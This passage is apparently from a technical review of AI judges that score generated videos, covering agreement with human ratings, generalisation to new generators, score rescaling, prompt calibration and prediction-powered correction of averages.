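RoboJudge-9B had the highest combined correlation of the 30 judges tested, 0.089 above Gemini. That gap overstates how much better it ranks videos, because its lead is only 0.034 on physical adherence and 0.066 on instruction alignment. The combined correlation pools the scores for both qualities, so it also falls when a judge scores one quality more leniently than the other. Gemini's squared error was twice as large on physical adherence as on instruction alignment, which suggests that its leniency differed between the two. Adjusting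 Gemini's two sets of scores separately might raise its combined correlation to about 0.66 without any training.

The trained judge may not be far behind a typical annotator. It matched the final human score exactly 47.3% of the time. In the last of four practice rounds, annotators matched each other exactly 52.9% of the time, up from 32.8% in the first. The 47.3% and 52.9% figures come from different videos, so the comparison is rough. The rise in agreement shows that the annotators learned a shared standard, which the trained judge then learned from their scores, while the general judges had only a written rubric.

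### Whether the gains carry over to new generators

A judge may learn characteristics of the generators in its training data, such as a typical background hiss, instead of what makes sound fit a picture. Testing on held-out videos does not reveal this if the same generators made the training and test clips. All ten SynthSync generators appear in both the training and test sets, and so do all ten generators in Ma and colleagues' test.

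*Beyond Time Shifts* also uses its trained judge to rank six newer systems, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, but reports no human ratings of their clips. Another test gives some indirect evidence of how well the judge works on new systems. The researchers generated 12 clips per prompt with LTX-2, which was not in the training data, and kept the clip the judge scored highest. On average, these clips did better than randomly chosen ones on all four of the other automatic measures tested. The judge therefore picks up something that those measures also detect, but some of them agree poorly with people.

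Ma and colleagues also tested their judge on two outside benchmarks with human labels. On VideoPhy2, training raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.18 to 0.35 for physical common sense, and from 0.41 to 0.57 for whether the video matched its description. On Physion-Eval, its detection score rose only from 0.06 to 0.09, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement on both benchmarks was much lower than on the researchers' own test. Judges trained elsewhere also did badly on the robot videos, where VideoPhy2's own judge had a combined correlation of 0.10.

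Yang and colleagues' comparison is a better test of how judges handle new generators, because their judges had trained only on real clips. But PEAVS, the older synchronisation measure, also learned from damaged real clips, and it almost failed when Guan and colleagues tested it on generated ones. A stronger test would train a judge on clips from all but one generator, compare its ratings with people's ratings of clips from the generator left out, and repeat this for each generator.

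For engagement, a new audience may matter as much as a new generator, because a trained judge such as Lim and colleagues' model reflects the preferences of the people who rated its training data.

### Rescaling a judge's scores

Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores corrects their average but not their correlation with human ratings. This is enough for a judge whose only fault is scoring too high, which does not need retraining. On Sora 2 clips, Omni-Judge's synchronisation scores averaged 4.37, while human ratings averaged 3.41. A developer could estimate this gap from a small set of human-rated clips and subtract 0.96 from every score, but the correlation with human ratings would still be only 0.167.

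Other adjustments have the same limit if they are monotone, meaning they never reverse the order of two scores. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to a clip with late thunder and a 4 to a clip with correctly timed thunder. A monotone adjustment might change these scores to 4 and 3, or make both 3.5, but it cannot rank the correct clip first. Adjusting each type of clip separately can help a little more. If the judge overrates cartoons but not lectures, lowering only the cartoon scores changes how cartoons rank against lectures, but not how cartoons rank against each other.

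The straight-line adjustment with the smallest squared error is

adjusted score = human average + r × (human spread / judge's spread) × (judge's score − judge's average)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and spread means standard deviation. The adjusted scores have r times the spread of human scores, so with a correlation of 0.167, almost every clip would get a score close to 3.4. This is score compression again, but here it happens because the judge's scores contain little information about each clip.

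A developer could instead stretch the judge's scores until they vary as much as people's do. The mean squared error would then be 2(1 − r) times the variance of the human scores, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Giving every clip the human average produces an error equal to the variance of the human scores, so stretching does worse than this whenever the correlation is below 0.5. A realistic spread can therefore make a poor judge hard to spot. For example, training widened the spread of scores from judges of medical answers but barely brought the scores closer to people's.

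### Calibrating the prompt in ReVAgent

*ReVAgent* uses "calibration" to mean revising the judge's instructions based on human ratings, without changing its weights or rescaling its scores. The revised instructions include descriptions of the scale, rated examples, statistics about the human scores and feedback on the judge's errors. New instructions can change how the judge interprets each video, so this method can also improve how it ranks the videos.

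The 45 raters were students on a data structures and algorithms course. They scored videos explaining maths and algorithms on six qualities, including legibility, the clarity of the reasoning and how well they felt they understood the explanation. The table compares their average scores with the judge's, both converted to a 100-point scale.

| Videos | People's average | Judge's average | Mean absolute error | Spearman correlation |
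|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 for calibration | 90.34 | 90.58 | 4.26 | 0.394 |
| 12 for development | 88.84 | 90.58 | 3.76 | 0.654 |
| 20 for testing | 89.32 | 90.80 | 4.48 | 0.640 |

An error of 4.48 is small, equal to about 0.22 on the original five-point scale. But the human averages were all close to 90, so a judge that gave every video a 90 might have done nearly as well. The correlation of 0.640 is better evidence that the judge could tell the videos apart, but if it is based on one score for each of the 20 test videos, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

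The study doesn't compare the judge with an uncalibrated version, so it can't show how much the human ratings helped. The researchers also used the judge on videos much worse than most of those the students had rated. The judge gave one generator, Wan2.1, an average score of about 22. Its low ranking is plausible because Wan2.1 often garbled text and diagrams, but the students' ratings averaged about 90, so they provide little evidence about what a score of 22 should mean.

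### Predicting how viewers will differ

A judge calibrated to the average rating cannot show how viewers differ. If half the viewers of the thunder video give the presenter a 2 and the other half a 4, predicting the share of viewers who will give each score would be more useful than predicting the average of 3.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses data in which many people labelled each item. Its target is the distribution of those labels, because some of the variation is not noise. Some statistical models instead assume that every item has one true label, which annotators' errors obscure.

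Estimating a distribution takes many ratings of each clip. Three raters of the thunder video would all give the same score 25% of the time, making the clip look uncontroversial. A dataset with three ratings per clip may be good enough for training a judge to predict an average but poor for teaching it which clips divide people.

Researchers could also model individual raters. The many-facet Rasch model includes each rater's severity, but severity affects every clip in the same way. It cannot explain why one viewer prefers fast presenters and another prefers slow ones. A model of taste would need a separate weight for each viewer:

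predicted score = clip's quality − viewer's severity + viewer's weight for pace × pace

For example, suppose a clip has a quality of 3 and a pace of 2, and two viewers each have a severity of 0. The model would predict a rating of 4 from the viewer whose weight for pace is 0.5, and a rating of 2 from the viewer whose weight is −0.5. Researchers could fit such weights for viewers, as Cao and colleagues did for LLM judges, but they would need enough ratings from each viewer and a judge that could measure pace reliably.

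### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

Developers often need only an average rating, such as the average engagement rating of a new system's videos. Prediction-powered inference estimates this average from many judge scores and a small random sample of human ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic method, which subtracts the judge's average error on the human-rated items from its average score on the other items.

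Suppose a judge gives 1,000 videos an average score of 4.3. On another 100 videos, it averages 4.4 and human raters average 3.5. The judge scored these 100 videos 0.9 too high on average, so the corrected average for the 1,000 is 3.4. This is slightly below the human average because the judge's scores suggest that the 100 videos were a little better than the 1,000.

*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

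estimate = people's average on the 100 + λ × (judge's average on the 1,000 − judge's average on the 100)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method's estimate of 3.4, while setting it to 0 leaves out the judge and gives 3.5. λ is calculated from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Relying fully on a poor judge can be worse than not using it. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the judge's scores is more than twice their covariance with people's scores. If both sets of scores have the same spread, this corresponds to a correlation below about 0.5. In the example, the basic method would increase the estimate's variance by 70% at a correlation of 0.2.

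The best weight reduces the variance by a fraction ρ² × N/(N + n), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores, N is the number of videos that only the judge scored, and n is the number that people also rated. The table uses N = 1,000 and n = 100.

| Correlation with people | Reduction in variance | Human ratings needed for the same precision without the judge |
|---|---|---|
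| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.4 | 15% | 117 |
| 0.6 | 33% | 149 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 239 |

A judge therefore saves the least human work where it agrees least with people. With Omni-Judge's correlation of 0.167 for synchronisation on Sora 2, 100 human ratings would be worth only about 103. Training can increase the saving. If the correlations of 0.65 to 0.77 that Guan and colleagues obtained were used in the same calculation, 100 ratings would be worth about 160 to 220.

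*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to find when a judge is worth using. It recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises against using a judge below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). By this standard, the judge of generated adverts in Song and colleagues' study would be borderline on marketing appeal (a correlation of 0.570) and not worth using on visual quality (0.345). The paper also recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system compared.

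Judge scores need correction even when they agree closely with human ratings. When Arawjo simulated two systems of equal quality, tests on uncorrected judge scores often found a difference. For ratings on a scale, these false positives were most likely when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level usually considered excellent. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little noise, so even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant. The corrected tests kept false positives close to the intended 5%.

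A judge can also be too inaccurate for its verdicts to be usefully corrected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that, for yes-or-no verdicts, a corrected judge gives more precise estimates than human ratings alone only within certain ranges of accuracy. Qwen3-Omni is an extreme case. In Wen and colleagues' test, it called all the original clips and 98% of the shifted ones synchronised. If its error rates were the same elsewhere, it would call between 98% and 100% of clips synchronised, whatever the true share was. A change of one percentage point in the share it called synchronised would then change the corrected estimate of the true share by about 50 points.

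A judge may also be better at comparing some pairs of systems than others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore gives the judge a separate weight for each pair. In its simulations, the average weight approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Correcting an average does not show which individual scores are wrong, so developers who send some items to human raters need a way to choose them. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests asking a person when the judge's preference between two items changes when their order is reversed, as an alternative to calling the result a tie.

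Sending human raters only the cases where a judge changes its answer misses those where it is consistently wrong. A model that labels nearly every soundtrack synchronised would rarely change its answer, so a clip with late thunder would be unlikely to reach a human rater. Looking for disagreement between several judges has the same weakness, because judges often make the same mistakes. *LLMs-as-Judges* lists overconfidence as a known bias of judges, so a judge's stated certainty may not help identify these errors either.

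Consistent engagement scores can also be misleading. In Chhun and colleagues' study of stories, the best judge's engagement scores varied very little across repeated runs, but its scores for individual stories agreed poorly with readers' ratings overall.

Developers can test whether a judge's confidence helps find its errors by having people rate a random sample and comparing the judge's error rates on confident and uncertain items. Suppose a judge is wrong about 200 of 1,000 videos, and people can check 200. Checking videos at random would find about 40 errors. Checking the judge's 200 least confident scores would find 80 if 40% of them are wrong, but no more than checking at random if only 20% are.

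This test is harder for engagement, because a judge that disagrees with one viewer may agree with the next. Several people should therefore rate each video, both in the test and when developers send cases to human raters. With only one rater, developers would be replacing the judge's opinion with one person's taste. Raters should also score a video before seeing the judge's verdict, since experts who reviewed EduPanel's scores missed many of the errors planted in them.

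Videos sent to human raters because the judge was uncertain are not a random sample, so their ratings can't be used as one to correct the judge's average. The judge's error on them may be unusually large or small, which would make the correction wrong for the other videos. A developer can set aside a separate random sample, or give every video a known chance of selection and weight its rating by the inverse of that chance. A video with a 10% chance of selection then counts ten times as much as one certain to be selected. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* uses such weights, but they make the estimate less precise when some of the chances are very small.
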